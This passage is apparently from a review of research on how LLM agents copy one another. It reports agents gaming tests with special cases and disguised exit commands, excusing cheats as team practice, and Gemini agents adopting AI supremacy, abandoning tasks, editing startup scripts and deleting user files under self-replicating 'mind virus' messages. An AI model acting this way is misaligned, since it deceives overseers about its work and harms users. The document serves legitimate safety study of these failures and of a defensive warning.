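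The researchers gave the social media side more support. When two users each supplied a copy of the same table, the models' answers moved towards the users by 34 percentage points on average, and every model switched sides. When one user supplied the table twice, the answers moved by 30 points, although no second user had endorsed it. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the answers moved by only 6 points and the models still sided with the government. Telling models that repetition should not influence them reduced this effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

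Much of what looks like conformity may therefore be a response to repeated text. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of their request, but all five included the full list. A cleaner test would be to tell the agent only once that 40 of the 49 others support fossil fuels. If the curve then flattened towards the diagonal, the models would not really be conforming to the majority. This matters in practice because one agent can repeat itself far more easily than it can recruit a majority.

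Majorities also seem to have little influence on models when the right answer is obvious. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people answered an easy question about what they saw after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time if one actor answered correctly, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave models a similar test and found rates of conformity indistinguishable from zero. When told the name of the experiment, gpt-oss-120B began to conform, while two Llama models still did not. Presumably gpt-oss-120B was imitating how people behave in Asch's experiment. Other tests of conformity could also measure imitation, rather than the influence of a majority, if models recognise them.

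Opponents have more influence when they give reasons. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that an agent deciding on behalf of a group became less accurate as more peers opposed it, and as those peers became more capable or argued at greater length.

### Conventions that emerge from pairs

Agents can also reach agreement without seeing the whole group's choices. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 and had each pick one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five games, and the instructions did not mention a wider population. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two recent Llama models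 agreed on one letter by about the 15th round, and an older Llama model took longer. Groups as large as 200 also reached agreement.

When Llama 3.1 70B agents could choose only Q or M, they split almost evenly on their first choice. Their second choice was almost always the letter their partner had just played, because agents that had matched kept their letter 99.4% of the time and those that hadn't matched switched 97.3% of the time. Copying one random partner is unbiased copying, which favors neither letter, so the two remained about equally common. By the third choice, however, the model had developed a preference in response to its history of games, and 56% of agents picked M, the increase that a content bias of about 0.25 would produce.

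Once a group had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always played the other one. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. For the models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

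Critics objected that the models might just be reproducing what they had learned about such games in training, and that it is trivial for an agent to repeat a winning letter. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers cited the groups' preference for particular letters and the tipping points. Their argument about the preferences is good, because repeating a winning letter would explain why a group agrees but not why it tends to agree on M.

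Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the game to far larger groups. They measured four models' response probabilities for each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five games, then used these to simulate the groups. The agents chose between pairs of socially loaded words. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where none existed. For example, Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their first choice, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

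As in the copying equations, luck mattered less in larger groups. Groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" over "White" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and always with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test on a few agents could therefore miss a bias that would appear every time in a large deployment.

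Flint and colleagues distinguish these collective biases from misalignment with human values. The agents were instructed to score points, and that goal never changed. An agent with that goal should play whatever its partner is likely to play, just as a driver keeps left in Britain and right in France.

### Does a source's status matter?

Few experiments vary a source's status while keeping its message the same. The closest is by Schuster and colleagues, who gave invented newspapers different circulation figures and invented social media accounts different numbers of followers. All 13 models tended to believe the more popular source. Academic titles had only a weak effect. The invented sources had no track records, so the preference could be prestige bias or an expectation that popular sources are more accurate.

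*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) varied the rank of two copies of GPT-4.1 nano. Each copy rated the tone of a film review, saw the other's rating and could then revise its own. A copy with the role of "senior expert and team leader" moved towards its partner's rating in 24% of trials, while a "junior trainee" did so in 59%. When both had equal rank, the figures were 43% and 44%. But the role descriptions also stated whose judgement took precedence, and the models were probably following that instruction, as Barkett suggests. In a pilot that mentioned only credentials and expertise, the gap between the two copies was six percentage points, small enough to be chance.

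When GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, was given senior rank over GPT-4.1 nano, the two models deferred to each other about equally often. Each moved towards the other's rating about 75% of the time. Barkett attributes this to the models being able to detect which of them was more capable. That seems unlikely, because they also deferred at nearly equal rates when their ranks were equal. Different models probably disagree more often than identical ones do, which gives both more chances to move.

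Real sources can have a stronger effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences for particular sources sometimes completely overrode the content, and that simple prompts often failed to prevent this. However, well-known sources have a reputation for accuracy as well as fame, so these results don't isolate the effect of prestige either.

There is even less evidence on moral questions. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, citing respected people did not change models' behavior detectably more than other persuasion techniques did, but the experiment was not designed to measure prestige bias.

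### Knowing whom to trust

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests of how well Claude models judge whom to trust. In the test for gullibility, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but the researchers didn't tell the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

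The other test measured whether groups could use facts that only one member knew. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together should have been enough to show that the other option was better. Mythos 5 groups voted for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected from chance, so the shared facts were misleading most of them and discussion wasn't correcting the error.

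Making agents less trusting would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second, and making them more trusting would do the opposite. An agent that ignores any claim made by only one colleague will be safe from the lying scout, but it will also ignore the only colleague who knows that the leading candidate invented a reference.

A better rule would depend on whether the others were in a position to know. Two scouts who saw the same road as the liar and reported something different have contradicted him, whereas colleagues who never checked the reference have no evidence either way. Mythos 5's results on both tests suggest that a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. Anthropic also observed agents failing to mention a crucial fact that only they had, and good judgement about trust doesn't help in that case.

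### From copied opinions to values

We can learn little about values from most of these experiments, because the agents were choosing letters, judging facts or naming an opinion. De Marzo and colleagues' political questions come closest to testing values, but the answers had no consequences. The models also had to answer with little or no reasoning, so a model that would have reconsidered after thinking about fossil fuels had no chance to do so.

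Agreement in a working group is also poor evidence that agents have influenced each other. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a project to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies of one model that all choose humane mouse traps may likewise have made that choice independently.

The reach test would be especially useful here because an agent that only follows the majority has no guidance when there is no majority to follow. An experimenter could tell a purchasing agent once that 40 of 49 other agents had paid extra for humane mouse traps, then compare its purchases with those of an agent that had heard nothing. Both agents would then arrange a shipment of live crabs without having seen what others chose for that task. If the first agent bought the humane traps but treated the crabs no better than the second agent did, it would have copied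 the purchase without acquiring the concern for animals behind it.

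## Experiments on rule-breaking copied from teammates

Copied rule-breaking is a better test of what an agent favours than copying a teammate's choice of letter, which requires the agent to give up nothing, because an agent that breaks a rule goes against its own instructions. Most experiments on copied rule-breaking concern reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how work is graded.

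The largest study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) in which one test contradicted the written task, so no correct program could pass every test. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while the faulty test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. An agent could pass by adding a special case for 7, but this would violate the task.

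Vaid's instructions forbade special cases and any tampering with the tests. An honest agent could not pass the tests, but it could stop, because the instructions also told agents to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, software labelled an entry "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so correct programs were always "rejected" and successful cheats were "accepted".

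### The effect of one accepted cheat

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model that cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect because the work agents saw came from live teammates. Some problems are more tempting to cheat on than others, and agents working on those were more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one.

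Vaid avoided this problem in other experiments by planting the cheats in the record. Adding a single accepted cheat to a record that had none raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 went from cheating in 9% of cases to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

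The starting rate of 44% for gpt-5.6-luna was probably due to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone with an empty record received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did. A hint about how the software would evaluate their work was therefore enough for many agents to cheat, even without a bad example. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues had found that stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of problems.

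Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. However, cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned, since an agent's chance of having one depended on how far cheating had already spread.

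### Majority, success or a working method

If an agent sees only one teammate, that teammate is the whole group, so a strong effect from that single example could still be conformity. A test for conformist bias therefore needs a record that includes several teammates. In one of Vaid's experiments, an unlabelled record showed the work of six teammates, only one of whom had cheated. Of 80 agents who saw it, 61 (76%) cheated. Unbiased copying would give a rate of 17%, and conformist bias would give a lower rate, because five of the six teammates had been honest.

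The effect of the number of cheats in view also counts against conformity, under which the first few examples should matter little. In the experiment with planted cheats, the first accepted cheat caused most of the increase in cheating, and two more raised the rates only to 100%, 94% and 68%.

Even the maximum content or payoff bias (B = 1) would produce a cheating rate of only 31% when starting from one cheater in six. The copying equation assumes that agents meet at random, but these agents could read all six entries and choose the one that solved their problem, so they were searching the record more than following the group.

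To test payoff bias, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the information around it. The table shows how often gpt-5.6-luna copied an accepted cheat with and without each change.

| Change to the record or instructions | Copying without the change | Copying with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| Remove the sentence explaining acceptance | 96% | 81% |
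| Remove the labels | 96% | 88% |
| Add a note that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |

Agents responded to signs of success, as payoff bias predicts, but most still copied a cheat after its author had been penalised. Most also copied a planted cheat labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer that decided which work to accept approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

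Agents could also judge success by running the tests themselves, which even a "rejected" cheat would pass. With neither labels nor the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents (64%) copied a planted cheat, compared with a cheating rate of about 6% when the record was empty. Seeing a working method therefore seems to have raised cheating by more than official acceptance added. These figures come from separate experiments, so this breakdown is only approximate.

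The form of the cheat also mattered. When another agent had written the cheat, 48 of 84 agents copied it, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written. This is a content bias, since some cheats were easier to adopt whoever presented them. The cheat's apparent source mattered less. All 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt.

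### A confession without any code

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested whether an example could spread cheating when there was no code to copy. They put 1,260 agents into teams of three, each with a different impossible task, and added a scripted teammate to each team. In some teams, this teammate announced that it had written the expected answer into its code and that "everyone does it". In others, it said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing.

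Across seven models, 66.2% of agents cheated after the confession, 62.9% with a silent teammate and 55.7% after the honest message. These differences are much smaller than Vaid's, which suggests that working code accounted for a large part of the effect there. But the averages include four models that almost always or never cheated. The other three averaged 88% after the confession, 80% with a silent teammate and 64% after the honest message. DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for most of the difference, with rates of 98%, 78% and 45%.

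Timing also limited the effect. The scripted teammate spoke only after every agent had run its tests once. By then, 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had cheated, and none of those agents read the message. The instructions were also more permissive than Vaid's. They forbade changes to the test file but not special cases in the solution, and stated that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, so an agent could reasonably have thought that a special case was allowed.

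### Why the ranking of models changes

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different ranking of models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models on a grader that could be fooled, until the models learned to fool it. They then showed other agents three, five or ten programs by these models, each marked as having passed the grader, and gave the agents a new task.

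One trick was an extra settings file that made the testing software report failures as passes. After seeing ten examples from a model that mainly used this trick, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied cheats and the one Claude model tested never did.

Differences between model versions could explain part of the reversal. Claude Opus 5 cheated in only 17% of its submissions in the same test, and Vaid used the later Opus 5.5. Unlike Vaid, Hu and colleagues did not tell the copying agents that such tricks were forbidden, so Claude Opus 4.7 may have taken the settings file for a normal part of the team's code. When the examples came from a model that mainly used a cruder trick, ending the test program before it could record a failure, Opus 4.7's cheating rate fell to 19%. Hu and colleagues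 point out that the settings files look like reusable testing equipment, whereas a bare exit command seems unrelated to the task.

Another difference is that Vaid's agents could never pass honestly, while those of Hu and colleagues sometimes could. When Hu and colleagues showed agents the error messages from failed attempts and let them try again, GPT-5.5 cheated in 25% of the tasks it had initially failed, again after ten examples that mainly used the settings file. Its earlier near-zero rate was partly due to a lack of pressure. How models rank on one such test is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on another.

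### When copied cheating grows

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating will grow as agents pass on their code. Suppose that each agent sees k passing programs from the previous agent, and that a small share x of those programs are cheats. The chance that an agent sees exactly one cheat is then about kx. Let θ₁ be the probability that an agent produces a working cheat after seeing one, and u₀ the probability that it passes honestly after seeing none. Each attempt produces about kθ₁x passing cheats and u₀ honest passes, so the share of cheats among passing programs is multiplied at each step by

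R = kθ₁/u₀

Cheating grows from a low level if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With five examples and an 8% chance of copying a single cheat, R is 1.33 if agents pass honestly 30% of the time, but only 0.5 if they do so 80% of the time. A cheat can therefore spread on hard tasks and die out on easy ones, even though agents are equally likely to copy it in both cases. In the content-bias equation, the corresponding multiplier for a rare idea is 1 + B.

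The experiments fitted this account. On the full set of tasks, honest programs generally diluted the cheating ones. On tasks that a model solved at most half the time, cheating often outlasted the model that introduced it, and in one series of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it increased after that model was gone.

The cheat also became easier to pass on as it spread, though no one designed it to. Later Gemini agents hid the exit command inside normal-looking code and added comments justifying it, and these comments became more frequent and persuasive. Another model, Qwen3-235B, cheated in 87% of its submissions after ten examples from the sixth agent, compared with 16% after examples from the original source. The comments may have persuaded it, or the better disguise may have made the cheat easier to adopt.

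### Warnings from honest agents

Honest agents could limit copying by warning their teammates early. When Vaid added a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents copying an unlabelled cheat fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. A message from the cheater recommending its approach had no effect. In the teams of six with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

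Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted. With the same warning, 82% of agents cheated when the record labelled the cheat "accepted", compared with 20% when it had no label. A note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record also had little effect, but that record showed the cheat as accepted too. With the note, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it. In the large networks, where no work was labelled, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

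A good example without an explanation can even increase cheating. When gpt-5.6-luna agents saw a record of six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The failures showed that honest work would not pass, but not that failing was acceptable. In the study by Ozer and colleagues, the honest teammate showed that it was acceptable by saying it had left the test failing and reported it.

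A warning may help partly by correcting an agent's mistake about what the user wants, since an agent that finds a conflict between a task and its tests has to decide which to trust. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, 44% of GPT-4.1 agents copied the cheat instead of 86%, and 32% of gpt-5.6-terra agents did so instead of 61%. For gpt-5.6-luna the share fell only from 95% to 81%, so most of those agents still copied the cheat.

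### Carry-over to a new problem

Vaid tested whether agents would continue to cheat on a second problem that had an empty record and the same kind of faulty test. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

The first problem was still in the context window, where the agent could look back at the accepted cheat and at its own solution, so this result did not show persistence. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each condition, a gap of that size would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Either the notes carried over little of the effect, or the experiment was too small to detect it.

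None of the 3,055 agents working on the second problem in the large networks cheated. This shows that a planted cheater does not always cause cheating to spread, and that the 30% rate in the other networks depended partly on the problem their agents were given. It was not a further test of carry-over, since each agent worked on only one problem.

### Permission, norm or value

The results so far could mean that agents learned a method of cheating, inferred permission, adopted a norm or acquired a value. An agent that infers permission believes that the people in charge will tolerate cheating. An agent that adopts a norm does what its team does, so it should stop cheating when it joins a team that follows the rules. An agent with a new value would favour passing tests over following rules even where nobody had approved of cheating and no teammate had cheated.

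The strongest evidence that agents cheated because they thought it was permitted is that so many did so after reading only the sentence about acceptance. Agents shown an accepted cheat also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out a model's actual motives. Vaid trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to detect whether the model treated cheating as permitted. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told that cheating was permitted, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35, but the margins of error overlap, so the result is weak evidence.

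In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) compared permission and example more directly. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and recommended a supplier of printer toner. The prompt mentioned a new environmental regulation, and suppliers with the relevant certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt mentioned no fine, the models chose a certified supplier 70% of the time on average. This fell to 52% when they were told that another office had used an uncertified supplier and escaped an audit, and to 17% when a manager had authorised them to use any supplier, a drop about three times as large.

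The agents responded more to the outcome of the violation than to the violation itself. If the other office had been fined for using an uncertified supplier, compliance rose to 91%, the same as when that office had complied and passed an audit. An agent that simply copied its peers would have complied less after the first story and more after the second. This looks like payoff bias, but both stories also made clear what the vaguely worded regulation required. In either case, the agents may only have changed their beliefs about the risk or the rule. Of the recommendations that violated the regulation, 96% mentioned it, so the agents had rarely forgotten it.

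The best evidence for a norm in the study by Ozer and colleagues comes from the cheaters' explanations. After the teammate's confession, 13.7% of cheating agents described their act as normal or standard practice, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent teammate. Several attributed it to the team, including a DeepSeek agent that told the user it was following "the team's established practice". This is striking after a single message, but most cheaters gave no such reason, and human and AI judges agreed only moderately on which explanations counted as appeals to a norm. An agent might also cite a norm to excuse something it would have done anyway.

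The evidence for a new value is weakest. An agent that had come to prefer cheating should cheat even when honest work would also succeed. Hu and colleagues tested something close to this by giving an agent several solutions to the same task and asking it to write the final version. Some agents often kept the cheat when it was the only solution that had passed the grader, but almost none did when an honest agent's solution had also passed. These agents seem to have cheated in order to pass, and stopped when they had a better way to do so.

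A more demanding test would use a different kind of rule from the one the agent saw broken. After seeing a cheat accepted in a programming task, an agent could be asked to certify that it had inspected a warehouse's mouse traps when its records showed no inspection. If it signed more readily than an agent that had seen only honest work, the example would have affected more than how it handles faulty tests. None of these studies included a task so different from the example, so they cannot rule out a broader change while the text is in the agent's context.

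The differences between models suggest that much depends on a model's earlier training. More than 90% of the Claude agents tested by Ozer and colleagues read the teammate's confession, and none of them cheated. Most reported the teammate to the user. DeepSeek agents read the same message and cheated almost every time. The message led some of them to break a rule they would otherwise have followed, but many would have cheated anyway, since 78% did so when the teammate said nothing.

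## Experiments on ideas passed along chains of models

An agent that copies a teammate's cheat can see the cheat directly, but in a large population most agents would encounter an idea second-hand, in whatever form the previous agent gave it. To spread far, an idea has to survive many retellings, and agents have to keep passing it on. Early experiments with chains of language models studied only the retelling, because the researchers told every model to produce a new version. Later experiments also studied whether agents would pass an idea on when their users had not asked them to.

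### What survives a retelling

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT shorten stories from earlier studies with human participants. ChatGPT then shortened its own version of each story twice more, and they counted which details survived. In a story about a flight to Australia, bad news (a neighbour with a nasty cold) survived more often than good news (a move to business class), by about 12 percentage points. Social details survived more often than other details by 32 points, and warnings of danger in product reports survived more often than other statements by 52 points. When a detail was ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, the retelling usually gave the worse interpretation.

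People show the same content biases when they retell this material. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model picked them up from its training data, because people had favoured such content when choosing what to write and share. Each experiment had only five chains of three steps, whereas *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a study of people, ran 60 chains for each version of a story. Most of the change came at the first step, so the results are better evidence of how one early model summarised than of what happens in long chains.

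Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps. Six models rephrased, continued or took inspiration from 20 texts, and software measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each version was. To find out where a property was heading, the researchers fitted a line relating its final value to its first value:

x₅₀ = I + s·x₀

If s is between 0 and 1, each further chain brings the property closer to I/(1 − s), which the researchers call the position of an attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if toxicity runs from 0 to 1, I is 0.02 and s is 0.1, a text that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.1 after 50 steps and to 0.03 after 100, close to the attractor at 0.022.

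Toxicity had the strongest attractors and soon fell to nearly zero. The attraction was weakest when models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they continued it, which gave them more freedom. Comparing models after a single step could be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's versions were at first less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

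More recent experiments track content as well as tone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined for dropping slabs on a car became a story about a small car receiving compensation for a collision with a rock. Translating through French distorted the texts much less. Less random output and stricter instructions also reduced the errors.

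Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next agent, 100 times in a row. An invented news article went from 26 facts to about nine, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted better than percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt. Other texts started out confident or hesitant, emotional or flat, but converged on moderate confidence and muted emotion. Human readers found the final versions more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

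The 2023 chains favoured bad news, while those of 2026 toned down negative emotion. Both the models and the instructions had changed in between. How the experimenter words the task partly determines where a chain ends up, since Perez and colleagues found a stronger pull when models had more freedom, and Mohamed and colleagues found fewer errors under stricter instructions.

A chain like Ghafouri and Ferrara's would probably weaken an essay against eating meat. Gemini tended to mute emotional passages, so after 20 steps the essay might read like a balanced overview of diets.

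### A coding team with one recruiter

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. The researchers, who included Anthropic staff and fellows, had another model, Kimi K2.5, write messages promoting an idea. They tested how well each message spread and had Kimi revise the best ones over several generations. They called an agent "infected" if it adopted the idea.

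In the first experiment, six agents shared a programming project for 30 turns each. One agent began with one of four ideas in its instructions and could only send messages. The other five had ordinary instructions, programming tools and a private memory file. In the fully connected network, the first agent could write to all five. In the other network, it could write to only one, which could then write to the rest. Two of the ideas were benign (concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans).

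At the end, each agent learned that its context was about to disappear and that it could write in its memory file one last time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the idea, counted as infection. For the idea about whales, an agent that only retold what it had heard scored 1, and an agent had to add its own proposals or arguments to score 3.

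This separates adopting an idea from forwarding it better than counting messages would, but it works less well for AI welfare. The opening message asked agents to name a right that machines are owed, and the judge gave a 3 for proposing specific rights. Agents were also instructed to log ideas from teammates. An agent could therefore reach the top score just by answering a colleague's question and logging teammates' ideas.

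The benign ideas infected agents running on almost every model tested. AI supremacy infected DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In the second network, ideas seldom got past the go-between. The researchers had evolved the messages in the fully connected network, where the first agent could do most of the persuading itself, so they had not selected for how well a second agent would pass them on.

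Some agents acted on the ideas. In one run, Claude Haiku agents wrote code for analysing whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no email. Gemini agents that took up AI supremacy left their assignments, wrote manifestos and edited startup scripts so that the text would reappear. They often discussed converting or shutting out agents that had not joined. More dangerous steps were rare. In 1 of 20 runs, an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted it. This behaviour passes the action test because it came at the expense of the assigned work, but the agents could still see the messages and kept receiving more.

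### Meetings needed for an idea to grow

The second experiment removed that constant reinforcement. Agents met in pairs, each with ten turns and its own sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The researchers wiped the context after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in files. These included the character file, SOUL.md, which began with OpenClaw's default text and, for the first agent, also contained the idea. Its partner counted as infected if, after the meeting, the partner's files contained material likely to make it spread the idea. Infected partners met new agents at the next step, or hop.

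The share of meetings that succeed is an estimate of p, the probability that one meeting passes the idea on. If a carrier meets k agents without the idea, it infects kp of them on average. After n rounds, one original carrier has led to about (kp)ⁿ new carriers in the latest round. That number grows if kp is above 1, or in other words if

k > 1/p

With p = 0.16, an idea spreads if each carrier meets more than 6.25 others on average. Carriers that meet six others pass the idea to 0.96 of them on average, so it slowly dies out. With seven meetings the average is 1.12, and the number of new carriers per round triples in ten rounds. With ten meetings the average is 1.6, and the number grows 110-fold over the same period. Even with seven meetings, there is a 30% chance that the idea dies out at the start because the first carrier passes it to nobody.

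The calculation assumes that p is the same at every hop, that the agents a carrier meets do not already have the idea, and that carriers keep the idea until they have finished all their meetings. The product kp corresponds to R in Hu and colleagues' account of copied cheating.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested beliefs and also messages that urged agents to take a particular action, and they recorded why meetings failed. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the threshold to their figures.

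| Carrier | Partner infected | Carrier did not pass it on | Partner did not take it up | Meetings needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, set up by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% | 2 |
| Later agent with the message in its character file | 55% | 23% | 22% | 2 |
| Later agent with the message only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% | 6 |

Agents often overlooked or dismissed the message when it was not in their instructions at the start of a session. This supports the view that a file loaded at every session is closer to being part of the agent than a file the agent has to look up.

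### Spreading without the belief

For beliefs, the experiment also tested whether the content survived. After a wipe, infected agents looked through their files and answered questions meant to bring out the belief indirectly. In one question, a user asked for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 2. In some chains, the score fell over ten hops while the success rate of meetings held steady.

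A message about the rights of AI systems turned into a promise to treat the next agent as real, with no mention of rights. A message about dependence on American technology became a concern for the Linux system the agents ran on. In a chain that began with AI supremacy, later agents described themselves as standing by until humans set their goals.

This looks like cultural attraction, with the retellings drifting towards things an assistant would readily say. OpenClaw's default character file pulled them in the same direction at every hop, as a shared prior does in iterated learning. The experiment's rules also helped the request to spread the belief survive longer than the belief itself. The chain continued only if an agent's files contained something likely to make it pass a message on, whether or not they contained the original belief.

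The same could happen in an open population. Suppose that each carrier meets eight agents, that p is 0.16, and that 30% of newly infected agents lose the belief but keep the request to pass something on. The total number of carriers then grows by a factor of 1.28 per round, so the message spreads. But the number carrying the original belief is multiplied by only 0.7 × 1.28, or 0.90, per round, so the belief dies out.

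### Copying word for word

Further breeding produced messages that avoided this drift by telling each agent to copy them exactly. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare them to quines, programs that print their own code. Gemini 3 Flash often overwrote its character file with the whole text. Claude Haiku did this less often, so the beliefs bred on it survived in additional files. Some beliefs now stayed mostly intact for ten hops. Four action messages spread at a steady rate, with actions ranging from saving a one-line advertisement to deleting files from the user's home directory.

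Attraction has no effect when messages are copied exactly, but selection can occur, because a change that helps a message spread will itself be copied. In chains of 20 hops, two of the four action messages accumulated changes, and some altered versions did better than the original in a follow-up test of 50 meetings. Successful changes included softer wording and a line crediting the message to a named agent. The researchers deleted everything except the character file between hops to make the changes easier to track, so the messages had little competition.

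Exact copying is poor evidence of persistence, however, because the agent can still read the original text. Notes in an agent's own words would be better evidence of a value, but beliefs faded largely through rewording. The action messages presented the action as helpful, for example by describing the user's files as junk that somebody else had left behind. An agent that believed this could have complied with its usual aims, without acquiring new values.

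### Which agents were susceptible

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread an action message. Even when the researchers put one in its character file, it deleted the message and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its character file was empty. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of these messages had been bred on Haiku for several generations, so a model that resisted them might still be vulnerable to messages bred on itself. The researchers tried breeding messages on Sonnet and failed, even when the action was harmless.

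Harmful content generally spread less well than benign content. Claude Haiku spread the benign beliefs but none of the harmful ones. The researchers bred the harmful beliefs on Gemini because every attempt on Haiku failed. Haiku did spread harmful actions once the message gave an innocent reason for them, so its resistance seems to depend on recognising the harm.

Idle agents with an empty character file were especially susceptible. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, but mainly because agents carrying the message worked on the project and did not pass it on. A ready-made personality did not protect an agent. For instance, one playing a pirate accepted a message in pirate dialect. Agents were much more suspicious when the researchers described their conversation as part of a social network. In a simulated network where messages competed with other posts, no message reached a second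 agent through posts alone. A search of Moltbook, a real social network for agents, found no clear case of sustained spread.

The best protection was a short paragraph at the end of the default character file. It warned the agent about self-spreading ideas and told it to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. This reduced the spread of action messages almost to zero. The researchers then bred more than 150 new messages to overcome the warning in Claude Haiku. None got past the first hop, and the most successful infected its first partner about 5% of the time. Some agents that had the warning even persuaded infected partners to clean up their files, which suggests that the message influenced those partners only weakly.

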